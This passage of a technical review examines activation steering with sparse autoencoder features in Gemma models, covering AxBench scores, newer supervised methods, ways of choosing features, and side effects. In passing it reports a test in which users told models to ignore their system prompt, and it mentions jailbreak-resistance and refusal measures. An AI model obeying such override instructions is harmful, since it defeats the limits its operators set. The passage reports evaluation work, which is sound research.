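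A score of 0.165 may be hardly better than no steering. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested three unsteered models on 50 AxBench concepts. The models scored between 0.15 and 0.17, because an answer sometimes touches on a concept by chance. These scores are not strictly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, who used a different judge and different concepts.

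Most of prompting's lead over LoReFT came from the larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, the two were nearly equal: LoReFT scored 0.701 and prompting 0.698 at layer 10, and 0.722 and 0.731 at layer 20. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting rose to about 1.07 and LoReFT only to about 0.77. A model that follows instructions better is also better at mentioning apple trees when told to, but it doesn't necessarily respond better to a vector. The SAE features averaged about 0.165 on both models.

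### ReFT-r1

Wu and colleagues designed ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation finetuning, to keep what is attractive about an SAE feature, a single direction with a name, while learning that direction from examples. One vector $\mathbf{w}$ has two jobs. To detect the concept, the method computes an activation at each token position $j$, much as an SAE encoder does:

$$a_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{x}_j \cdot \mathbf{w}\right)$$

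During training, it takes the average of the $k$ largest activations in the text and adds that amount of $\mathbf{w}$ to the residual stream:

$$\mathbf{x}_j' = \mathbf{x}_j + \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m \in \mathrm{top}\,k} a_m\right)\mathbf{w}$$

Training then adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ to minimize

$$-\sum_t \log p\left(y_t \mid \text{instruction},\, y_{<t}\right) + \lambda \sum_{m \notin \mathrm{top}\,k} a_m$$

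where $y_t$ is token $t$ of an example answer that contains the concept, and $p$ is the probability that the steered model gives it. The first term rewards a direction that makes the model write such answers. The second penalizes activation on all but the $k$ strongest tokens, so that the direction stays quiet where the concept is absent. After training, an experimenter steers by adding $\alpha\mathbf{w}$ with a fixed factor $\alpha$, just as with an SAE feature.

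ReFT-r1 is roughly an SAE feature that uses the same vector as its encoder and decoder and is trained on its effect on the model's output instead of on reconstruction. An SAE's training objective doesn't include how increasing a feature changes the output. This is probably the main reason ReFT-r1 scored 0.543 and SAEs scored 0.165, since at test time both methods steer in the same way and differ only in the directions they use.

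Wu and colleagues also trained ReFT-r1 on 16,000 concepts, which gives a labeled dictionary about the size of a small SAE. This approach can improve on an SAE's directions, but it can't discover concepts beyond those it is given, which in this case came from SAE labels.

### Good detectors that steer badly

AxBench also tests concept detection. Each method scores texts with and without a concept, and the benchmark uses the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) to measure how well the scores separate the two groups. AUROC is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

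The SAE features scored 0.695 and difference in means scored 0.942. When Wu and colleagues instead used the labeled examples to choose the feature that best separated them, the SAE's score rose to 0.917. This suggests that the dictionary usually did contain a good detector for the concept, but the label was attached to a different feature. Even so, 0.917 is only slightly higher than the 0.914 scored by a classifier that only counts words.

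The SAE features that were better at detecting concepts scored 0.157 on steering, slightly below the 0.165 of the features with the matching labels. This suggests that bad labels were not the main reason for the weak steering results. Detection and steering differed even more for linear probes, which detected concepts about as well as difference in means did, with an AUROC of 0.940, but steered worse than either kind of SAE feature.

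A general reason for this is that, as Jørgensen and Hansen point out, the weights that detect a signal best needn't resemble the signal. Suppose a concept raises one number in the residual stream by 1, while unrelated noise moves that number and a second one up and down together. The best classifier subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise. Steering with the classifier's weights then pushes the second number down, although the concept doesn't affect it.

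Choosing an SAE feature by how well its encoder detects a concept is similarly risky, because steering uses the decoder. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* instead filters features by output score and reports much better AxBench results.

### What happens as the strength rises

For all methods that add a vector, raising the steering factor increases the concept rating but lowers the ratings for instruction-following and fluency. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes this decline as monotonic and reports that ReFT-r1 and difference in means both collapsed at high steering strengths on Gemma-2-9B.

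The harmonic mean gives a score of 0 at both ends of this range. At a low factor, the model answers the request but the concept is missing, and at a high factor, the concept is everywhere but the model no longer answers the request. A method gets credit only if the concept appears at a lower factor than the one at which the model stops answering the request. For many SAE features, it seems that no factor meets both conditions, or that the range of factors that do is narrow enough to fall between two of the 14 settings.

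Choosing the factor on only five instructions may lower the scores of weak methods more than strong ones. If 12% of a feature's answers score above zero at its best factor, which is about the middle of the range that the SAE average allows, all five answers at that factor will score zero about 53% of the time. The selection may then pick a worse factor that produced one answer above zero by chance. Prompting avoids this loss because it has no factor to choose. Averaging over 500 concepts removes random error from the final score but not this loss. Jørgensen and Hansen later used 20 instructions for each feature, partly to make the choice more stable. Better selection alone is unlikely to close the large gap with prompting.

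### Was the test fair to SAEs?

Taking concepts from the SAE's own labels gives every concept a feature that supposedly represents it, but it can also put the SAE at a disadvantage. Many of the labels are shallow or wrong, and AxBench then tests a feature on something it doesn't represent. The trained methods don't have this problem, because GPT-4o-mini wrote their training examples to match the label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this. Their test with features chosen from examples partly addresses the problem, but only for detection, as explained above.

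Another difficulty is that some labels describe low-level patterns in text, such as punctuation or fragments of code. It isn't obvious how a good answer about holiday plans, for example, would incorporate them. This should lower every method's scores, and may partly explain why even prompting averaged less than half of the maximum.

Another complaint is that AxBench steers the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B with SAEs trained on the base model. Tuning changes the activations somewhat, so the features may fit the tuned model less well. The effect was probably small, because scores were no better on average for the 9B model, whose SAEs were trained on the tuned version.

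Jørgensen and Hansen argue that prompting is an unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. The objection is good for judging how well a method captures the model's internal representations, but poor for choosing which method to use, since users benefit from instruction tuning without extra work. Jørgensen and Hansen also note that Wu and colleagues used the SAEs that already had labels on Neuronpedia, and that these have relatively many features active at once. Sparser SAEs might have steered better, although Jørgensen and Hansen's own results suggest that sparsity isn't crucial.

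The choice of addition over clamping doesn't explain the result either. Wu and colleagues tried clamping as well, and it did worse.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples and the steering prompts and then judged the answers. A model may prefer text that resembles its own, which would favor prompting and the trained methods over SAE features. Nobody seems to have measured this bias on the original results. Xenos and colleagues offer some reassurance. They had 23 people rate 296 generations from their own AxBench experiment, and the ratings gave the same ranking of methods as their judge model, Qwen-2.5-32B.

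The training examples also have the same form as the test, an everyday instruction followed by an answer that incorporates the concept. ReFT-r1, LoReFT and LoRA are therefore trained on the task itself, unlike SAE features. This is an advantage of supervised methods, not a defect of the benchmark, but their scores may not carry over to tasks that differ from the examples.

### Higher scores in 2025 and 2026

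The January 2025 table is out of date for supervised methods. Most later papers report results only for layer 20, and the table below compares their best scores with the original methods' scores at that layer.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
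| RePS, single vector (May 2025) | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| RePS, LoReFT version (May 2025) | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| HyperSteer (June 2025) | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR (May 2026) | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS (May 2026) | 1.025 | 1.185 |

Wu, Yu and colleagues, several of whom worked on AxBench, introduced Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). Earlier training only made the example answers more likely. RePS uses two answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. It trains the vector so that adding it makes the model favor the answer with the concept, and removing its direction from the residual stream makes the model favor the other. On Gemma-2-2B, the LoRA and LoReFT versions beat prompting, but on the 9B model no version did.

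Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested the larger Gemma 3 models, using 100 concepts and allowing longer answers. Prompting scored 1.486 on the 12B model and 1.547 on the 27B model, while the best RePS vectors scored 1.230 and 1.269. Vectors were clearly better at suppressing a behavior when the user told the model to ignore its system prompt. In that test, a system prompt telling the 27B model to avoid the behavior scored at most 0.275 out of 2, compared with 0.734 for a RePS vector.

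*HyperSteer* (2025) replaces separate training for each concept with one large network. The network takes a description of the concept and the model's activations on the request, and outputs a steering vector. Users can therefore steer towards a concept without anyone having collected examples of it. HyperSteer scores lower on concepts outside its training data, at 0.608 on the 2B model and 0.934 on the 9B model.

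The idea behind A-PSR is to copy what a prompt does. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took answers that a model had written with a steering prompt, ran the model on the same answers without the prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore let the strength depend on the token:

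$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u} + b\right)\mathbf{z}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the steering direction, and the trained vector $\mathbf{u}$ and number $b$ determine how strongly to apply it at each token. A-PSR does this at every layer, and training minimizes the squared difference between the resulting activations and those the prompt produces. A-PSR scored higher than prompting on AxBench because its concept ratings were higher, but on the 2B model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the request.

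Heyman and Vandeputte's simplest variant changes the model the way an SAE feature does, by adding one fixed direction. They add it at one layer with equal strength at every token, but train it to imitate the effects of a prompt. It scored 0.903 on Gemma-2-9B, nearly five times as much as the SAE features. On the 2B model it scored only 0.311, which is still twice the SAE's score. Much better directions than the SAE features therefore exist, at least for the larger model, so the form of the intervention alone can't explain the weak results for SAEs.

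Flow-based Activation Steering (FLAS), from Jin and colleagues, has the highest scores so far. A trained network takes the concept's description as input and moves the activations in three small steps, each based on their current values. With a single strength for all concepts, FLAS scored 1.015 on the 2B model and 1.113 on the 9B model for concepts that were not in its training data. Prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091 on the same concepts. FLAS's lead on the 2B model is large, but its lead of 0.022 on the 9B model could be chance, because the 95% confidence interval that Jin and colleagues give for the 2B score is about ±0.046.

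FLAS is far more expensive to train than a vector that costs a fraction of a cent. Its network has 98 million parameters for the 2B model and 255 million for the 9B model, and it needed thousands of training concepts to outperform prompting. Those concepts came from AxBench's larger set, which is built from SAE labels. SAEs may be more useful here for supplying training concepts than for supplying directions.

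Vectors computed without gradient descent have also improved. Xenos and colleagues take the average activation for a concept, subtract the average over all concepts in the set, and keep only the part of the result that lies along directions in which activations vary more across the concept's own texts than across texts about other concepts. On Gemma-2-9B, this method scored 0.84, compared with 0.48 for difference in means and 1.03 for prompting. To test whether the filtering removes accidental patterns, they built training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. The unfiltered vector's score fell by 46%, and the filtered vector's by only 12%. Accidental differences between the two sets of texts are therefore one cause of poor steering vectors, and researchers can partly correct for them.

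### Counting more side effects than AxBench does

AxBench records side effects only if they make an answer less relevant or less fluent, so a steered model could lose half of its arithmetic ability and still get a full score. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SteerScope, which re-tests 23 methods on AxBench concepts and adds measures of language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following, social bias, truthfulness, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks.

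They plot each method's concept rating against the average of eleven side effects, at every strength. On both Gemma 2 models, no method that changes activations, including A-PSR and FLAS, reached a higher concept rating than prompting without also causing more side effects. The average weights all eleven measures equally, so a user who cares about only one or two could reach a different conclusion. Some methods did beat prompting on particular measures. Methods that use directions without training them on the model's output, including SAE features and difference in means, generally had the worst trade-offs.

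Some of the results for Gemma-2-2B show the drawbacks of the newer methods. Ratings run from 0 to 2, and changes are relative to the unsteered model on the same English instructions. The last column gives the share of the improvement in overall score that remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Method | Rise in concept rating | Fall in relevance | Fall in fluency | Kept in other languages |
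|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 57% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

A-PSR brings in the concept more reliably than a prompt but loses more than four times as much relevance. FLAS gains only a little over prompting on the concept and loses six times as much relevance, which is hard to reconcile with its lead on the AxBench score. Yang and colleagues used a different model to write the training examples and the prompts, and tested only 50 concepts here, so some of the disagreement may come from the setup. Difference in means loses almost as much relevance and fluency as it gains in concept rating. Yang and colleagues show only the methods that raised the overall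 score by at least 0.1, which excludes both the SAE features with matching labels and those chosen with labeled examples.

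## Whether choosing better features closes the gap

AxBench took each concept from the label of one feature and steered with that feature, without first checking whether turning it up changed what the model writes. If many of these features were poor choices, we can't infer much from their low average about how well a better-chosen feature would steer. Several groups have since tested this and found features that steer well, but much of the improvement they report comes from testing fewer or easier concepts.

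### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, released in May 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov distinguish two roles a feature can have. Input features detect patterns in the text the model is reading, while output features change which words it writes next. To measure both roles, they apply the logit lens to a feature's decoder direction and keep the 20 tokens it promotes most.

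The input score is the share of a feature's most activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, the model reads a neutral opening, "In my experience,", once normally and once with the feature turned up strongly. Each time, Arad and colleagues take whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest as a prediction for the next word and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $r$ is that token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is the difference:

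$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked thousandth keeps 99.6% of its probability in this formula. In practice, the output score is therefore close to the increase in a single token's probability. Computing the score requires no labeled examples and takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor, or roughly 27 hours for a dictionary of 16,384 features.

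Two features from Gemma 2 show the difference. One is active on the word "primary", and its decoder direction also points to "primary", so its input score is 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. When Arad and colleagues steered moderately with this feature and had the model continue "She saw a", the model wrote about a teacher. At a high steering factor it repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The second feature points to "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At its best strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, the model only repeated "hair". A high output score therefore indicates that the feature promotes the expected word and that there may be a strength at which the text stays coherent, but the text can still break down when the steering is too strong.

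The "primary" feature promotes what usually follows the word that activates it, as does the month feature in the study by Chalnev and colleagues. Arad and colleagues found the same pattern in features that score highly on both measures. One such feature is most strongly associated with "contact" but makes the model write "lenses".

Output scores depend heavily on a feature's layer. In a random sample of 100 features per layer, features in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, one of the two layers where AxBench tested that model, is just before the halfway point, so many of its features may have been poor candidates for steering.

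Later work supports the distinction. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model investigate 250 features of Gemma-2-2B by running experiments on each. For 215 features, it produced good descriptions of both the text that activates the feature and the effect of steering with it. The two descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29% of these features. For 64%, the concepts were different but related. For example, one feature is active on text about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. For the remaining 7%, the concepts had no apparent connection. One of these features is active on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". These proportions are approximate, since two researchers who independently classified 40 of the features agreed on 70% of them.

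Scores based on activations can also be wrong about the direction of an effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares one such score with the measured effects of steering. The score had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of the pairs tested, depending on the setting, and its median size was 130 to 400 times that of the effect.

### The AxBench re-test

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B, leaving out features whose output score fell below a threshold. The table shows their results alongside the original ones.

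| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, re-test without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original result | 0.602 | 0.580 |
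| LoReFT, original result | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Prompting, original result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

"SAEs Are Good for Steering — If You Select the Right Features" reports a two- to threefold improvement from choosing features by output score. That figure compares the paper's filtered scores with the original AxBench scores, which gives ratios of 2.9 at layer 20 and 3.4 at layer 31. But the paper's unfiltered scores were already much higher than the original ones. Compared with those unfiltered scores, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the apparent gain was present without filtering.

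Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores rose either because they drew different instructions or because a language-model judge's scores are unstable. They also changed the judge from GPT-4o-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and took the instructions for mathematical concepts from a set of school math problems.

A less visible change was in how they combined the ratings. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer and then averages over answers. Arad and colleagues average each rating over five answers first and then take the harmonic mean, which can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. Suppose three of the five answers follow the instruction fluently but leave out the concept, and the other two are fluent and full of the concept but ignore the instruction. No answer succeeds, so AxBench gives the feature 0. With the averages taken first, the ratings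 are 0.8 for the concept, 1.2 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and the score is

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.8} + \frac{1}{1.2} + \frac{1}{2}} \approx 1.16$$

This is the same flaw as in the scoring used by Chalnev and colleagues. How much it contributed is unknown, but it applies to every SAE score in the re-test and none of the competing methods' scores, which come from the original AxBench paper. The comparison between filtered and unfiltered features is therefore much more reliable than the comparison between SAE features and LoRA.

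Arad and colleagues also write that the filtered features reach 90.7% of the performance of the best method that works on the model's internal representations at layer 20. The best such method in their table is ReFT-r1, with 0.630, and the filtered features' 0.546 is 86.7% of that. It is 90.7% of LoRA's 0.602. At layer 31 the filtered features scored higher than ReFT-r1, but not higher than LoRA. The abstract of the November 2025 conference version of *SAEs Are Good for Steering* describes the result as matching existing supervised methods. That is too strong, because LoReFT is supervised and scored 0.777 and 0.764 at the two layers. Prompting scored about twice as high as the filtered features at both layers.

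### What happens to the other concepts

In AxBench each concept has exactly one feature, so removing a feature also removes its concept from the test. If the feature for "terms related to apple trees" has a low output score, the filter drops that concept rather than finding a better feature for it, and the average is taken over the remaining concepts. Steering towards each of those works exactly as well as it did before.

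This makes the comparison with other methods harder to interpret, because their scores are averages over all 500 concepts, and the dropped concepts may be harder for every method. If the filter tends to remove labels for punctuation and code fragments, for example, then prompting, LoRA and ReFT-r1 would also score higher on the remaining concepts. Arad and colleagues could have checked this by recomputing the other methods' averages on only those concepts.

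They don't report how many concepts pass the filter. In their random sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features, and their best AxBench results used a threshold ten times higher. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, provide a closer estimate for layer 20. They applied a similar filter, with a threshold of 0.01, to the 300 features of Gemma-2-9B that seemed most related to harmful requests at that layer, and 75 passed. If AxBench's features pass at the same rate, about 125 of the 500 concepts would remain at 0.01, and fewer at 0.1. More might remain at layer 31, since output scores are higher in later layers.

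The number of concepts that survive the filter matters to anyone who wants to steer towards a concept of their own choosing. If we count each dropped concept as a zero, at least $0.293/0.546$, or 54%, of the 500 concepts must survive at layer 20 for the filter to improve the overall average. At layer 31, where the filter helped less, 82% must survive. A user could fall back on the unfiltered feature for a dropped concept, but then the overall average is the same as with no filter. Falling back on a prompt would work better, but the user could have used a prompt from the start.

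The filter is still useful for avoiding wasted effort. It takes few resources to run, and users can identify features that probably won't work before spending hours tuning the steering strength.

### Does the output score work elsewhere?

Liu, Li and colleagues tested the output-score filter on the 500 AxBench concepts for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They reused one set of steered answers throughout, which avoids the differences in judges and instructions that complicate the earlier comparison. Because the filter drops some concepts, they measured the average score at every level of coverage (the share of concepts kept) and took the area under that curve. With no filter, the curve is flat at 0.140.

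Their own filter uses a language model to judge, from descriptions of a feature's input and output, whether the feature looks suitable for steering towards the concept. Its area was 23.2% larger than with no filter and 30.5% larger than with the output-score filter. This implies that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter ($1.232/1.305 = 0.944$). Liu, Li and colleagues call this a null result, which seems right for a difference of that size.

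This result doesn't refute the earlier finding, because Liu, Li and colleagues didn't repeat their test on the 9B model, and an average over all coverage levels could hide a benefit that appears only when the filter keeps very few concepts. But it suggests that the output score is not a general solution. In the smaller model, many features with high output scores produced text that was repetitive or ignored the instruction. The score is based on the next word after one strong push, so it may be a poor guide to whether the model can still give a 128-token answer under a weaker push.

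Their own filter seems better, but the scores remain low. A 23.2% increase on 0.140 gives an average of about 0.17, compared with 0.731 for prompting at the same layer in the original benchmark. The filter also needs a lot of language-model text. Investigating one feature took about 760,000 tokens, so 500 features would need nearly 400 million.

Khan and colleagues show that a feature can pass an output-score filter and still have little effect. They looked for the smallest steering factor at which a feature raised the model's refusal rate on potentially unsafe prompts by 10 percentage points. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 73 of the 75 features that passed the filter produced this increase. At layer 36, only 54 of 100 did within the range tested, although Arad and colleagues had found the highest output scores in the last third of the model. Late features may strongly promote particular words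 but have little influence on decisions such as whether to refuse. Part of the shortfall may come from the measurement, because Khan and colleagues' keyword test detected only 57.5% of refusals.

### Choosing features that change the model's confidence

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, proposed a different way to choose. They turn up a feature after a neutral opening and measure how the probability $p_{\max}$ of the model's most likely next token changes:

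$$\Delta C = -\log p_{\max}^{\text{steered}} + \log p_{\max}^{\text{unsteered}}$$

A large negative $\Delta C$ means the feature makes the model more certain of its next word, and a large positive value means it makes the model less certain. Features are selected from both ends of this scale. Unlike the output score, $\Delta C$ does not depend on which word the feature promotes, so it can show that a feature has an effect but not whether that effect is related to the feature's label.

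They tested this on 90 SAEs they had trained, 30 for each of three models, using 100 labeled features per SAE and AxBench scoring.

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score. The scores in the table imply improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, which average 30%. The 52.5% figure may be an average of the ratios for individual SAEs, which a few very low starting scores can strongly affect.

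Both figures probably overstate the benefit. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues tried several sets of features, which could be as small as one to five from each end of the scale, and kept whichever set steered best. With so few features and five test answers for each, the best set will look good partly by luck. They gave the output-score method sets of the same size, but that doesn't correct for choosing the size to suit their own method. The results also don't show how well steering would work for a user who wants a particular concept, because the selection usually drops most of the 100 concepts.

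Features chosen only by label scored between 0.13 and 0.17 with SAEs of five different designs, and Liu, Li and colleagues measured 0.140 with Google's SAEs. These results are close to the original AxBench average of 0.165. The unfiltered scores of 0.293 and 0.387 in the re-test by Arad and colleagues are the exception, which is another reason to attribute their higher values to the changes in scoring and setup.

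### Do more interpretable features steer better?

Wang and colleagues asked more broadly whether SAEs with more interpretable features also steer better. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature from some of its activating text, then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. They compared this measure with steering performance using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of SAE pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders.

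The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its steering performance was 0.298, meaning that the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This association is real but modest, and because it concerns whole SAEs, it doesn't establish that the more interpretable features within one SAE steer better.

They then report that the correlation vanishes among the features that steer best, falling to −0.069. However, this figure relates interpretability to the percentage by which selection improved an SAE's steering score, not to the score after selection. If the more interpretable SAEs started somewhat ahead and selection improved all SAEs by about the same percentage on average, the correlation would be near zero even though the more interpretable SAEs were still ahead. The result therefore gives no reason to think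 that interpretability is irrelevant to good steering.

### Labels from Stack Exchange

In a May 2026 paper, Jørgensen and Hansen took the features' labels to be the main problem and replaced them. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, question-and-answer sites on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. Users tag their own posts, so a post about Major League Baseball might carry the tag "baseball". For each feature, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it is active, and used this to predict whether the post has a given tag. A feature that predicts a tag well gets that tag as its label. They considered only tags with at least 50 posts, removed features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs per forum.

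They then steered Gemma-2-9B by clamping each feature at its own strength. They chose each strength using 15 instructions instead of AxBench's five, tested it on five others, and repeated this with different splits. As a check, they ran the same test on 100 random features with their usual Neuronpedia labels. Those scored about as badly as in AxBench, so better tuning alone doesn't explain the results that follow.

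With the new labels, features from several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. This held at two layers, one of which was not used to develop the method. It is the best evidence so far that Gemma's SAEs contain features that can steer somewhat reliably. The paper's claim in its title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines is fair for difference in means and probes. However, prompting still did better, and the method failed on Llama-3.1-8B, which Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer well with public SAEs.

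Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train LoRA on the new tags, which weakens their comparison with it. LoRA would probably have scored higher on them, because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than many of AxBench's labels, and prompting scored clearly higher on the tags than on the original concepts. LoRA was also no longer a demanding standard by 2026, since a single RePS vector had already scored much higher on the same model, though on AxBench's own concepts.

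The output score made only a modest difference. Features chosen by the method steered better than random ones even without the output-score filter, and even when Jørgensen and Hansen judged them by their old Neuronpedia labels. Choosing features that closely track a common topic therefore seems to find many of the same good features as the output score does. This is somewhat surprising because the topic test uses only activations, which Arad and colleagues consider a poor guide to steering. One explanation is that a feature active throughout a post about baseball represents the subject, while one active on a single word, such as "primary", may only help predict the next word.

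The best features nearly matched prompting on how well the concept appears in the answer, so most of the remaining gap in the overall score must come from answers that are less fluent or less relevant. Seven sample answers in the appendix each scored 1 out of 2 for fluency. When a feature for China was turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing. With a feature for alcohol turned up, it correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in products, but they still see value in it for research.

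They also found answers that the judge had scored too harshly. When steered with a feature labeled as ornithology, the model described Walt Disney as a plain bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge gave the answer 0 for the concept. The judge was sometimes too lenient as well. When a user asked for names for a video channel about applying to graduate school, the model, steered with a dinosaur feature, suggested names for a dinosaur channel, and the judge gave it full marks for following the instruction.

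### Using several features at once

A single feature may steer weakly because the SAE has divided one concept among several features, which researchers call feature splitting. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, try to recombine these features. They start from methods that compare feature activations on desired and undesired answers, rank features by the difference, and steer with the top 100 or more together.

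They first showed that such rankings are imperfect. They kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with random features ranked between 50 and 150. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100. Beyond a point, adding more features didn't help and sometimes hurt. Their method therefore takes high-ranking features and adds others with similar decoder directions, giving less weight to the less similar ones.

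This improved four existing methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B across three tasks: following a supplied text when it contradicts what the model learned in training, changing the sentiment of a text, and making a text less toxic. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 4.5 percentage points. On the larger Gemma 3 12B, most gains were under 2 points, and one result got slightly worse. Fluency barely changed.

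More importantly, the same table shows that nearly all of these feature sets did better than an ordinary difference-in-means vector on both smaller models. On Llama-2-7B, the best set made 85.3% of outputs non-toxic, compared with 67.9% for the vector. The exception was the knowledge task on Gemma-2-2B, where the vector was slightly ahead of every set. SAE features can therefore improve on a steering vector when someone uses labeled examples to choose many of them. The SAE then filters out irrelevant parts of the difference between two sets of texts, but the user needs examples again, as with the vector. The study does not compare these methods with prompting.

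The initial choice of features also limits how much adding their neighbors can help. For the toxicity task, one method's highest-ranked feature is labeled "creativity and personal expression related to arts and design". Another highly ranked feature concerns differing values in relationships, and one of the neighbors added to it concerns programming errors. If such features don't affect toxicity, adding similar ones won't help, as Liu, Wang and Zou acknowledge.

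### Finding a feature for a given concept

These studies show that some features steer well, including the hair feature and many of those that Jørgensen and Hansen matched to tags. But their method keeps only the feature-tag pairs that looked best, at most 550 per layer from a dictionary of about 131,000 features. A user who wants the model to mention beekeeping needs to know whether the dictionary contains a feature that produces text about beekeeping, and how to find it.

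Results from image models suggest that such gaps are common. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that 1,322 of 12,000 features, or 11%, met its standard for steerability. A quarter of the dictionary gave access to about 550 of 5,000 test words, and the full dictionary would presumably cover more. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an SAE with 65,536 features covered 96% of a small set of visual concepts but missed 27% to 45% of the concepts in two larger sets, even though those concepts related to its training images. The second study proposes adding user-specified concepts to the SAE's learned features, which again requires someone to name the concepts in advance.

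One can object that this asks too much of an unsupervised method. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) points out that AxBench assumes a fixed list of concepts, whereas methods such as SAEs discover their own. A researcher who wants to learn what a model represents can reasonably start from the features, examine what each one does, and set aside those that do nothing. But the objection is weaker against AxBench than it might seem, because AxBench took its concepts from the SAEs' own labels. It also doesn't apply to a user who starts with a concept, as most users of a steering tool would.

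A direct test would keep all 500 concepts and search the whole dictionary for the feature that best produces each one, instead of dropping a concept when its assigned feature fails. Descriptions of what features promote, like those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, could guide the search. AxBench came closest by using labeled examples to choose features, but it ranked them by how well they detected a concept rather than by what they made the model write. None of the later studies of output scores ran this search on the full set of concepts. Until a study does, the filtered scores are best read as estimates of how well SAE steering works for concepts that have a good feature.

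## Why steering a feature has side effects, and whether they can be predicted

Steering with a feature can change other behavior even when it reliably produces the intended concept. Choosing features by output score or by topic, as the re-tests of AxBench did, strengthens the intended effect but doesn't measure what else changes. Researchers have proposed several explanations for these side effects. Feature directions may overlap, so steering along one also steers partly along others. The encoder that detects a concept is a different vector from the decoder that writes it. Concepts that occurred together in the training data may be linked inside the model. Adding a large vector may put the model into a state it never reaches in normal use. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but it matters which problem does the most damage because each would call for a different remedy.

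### Overlapping directions

Google's smaller SAEs for Gemma-2-2B fit 16,384 directions into a space of 2,304 dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular to each other. Cosine similarity measures how much two directions overlap, and is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

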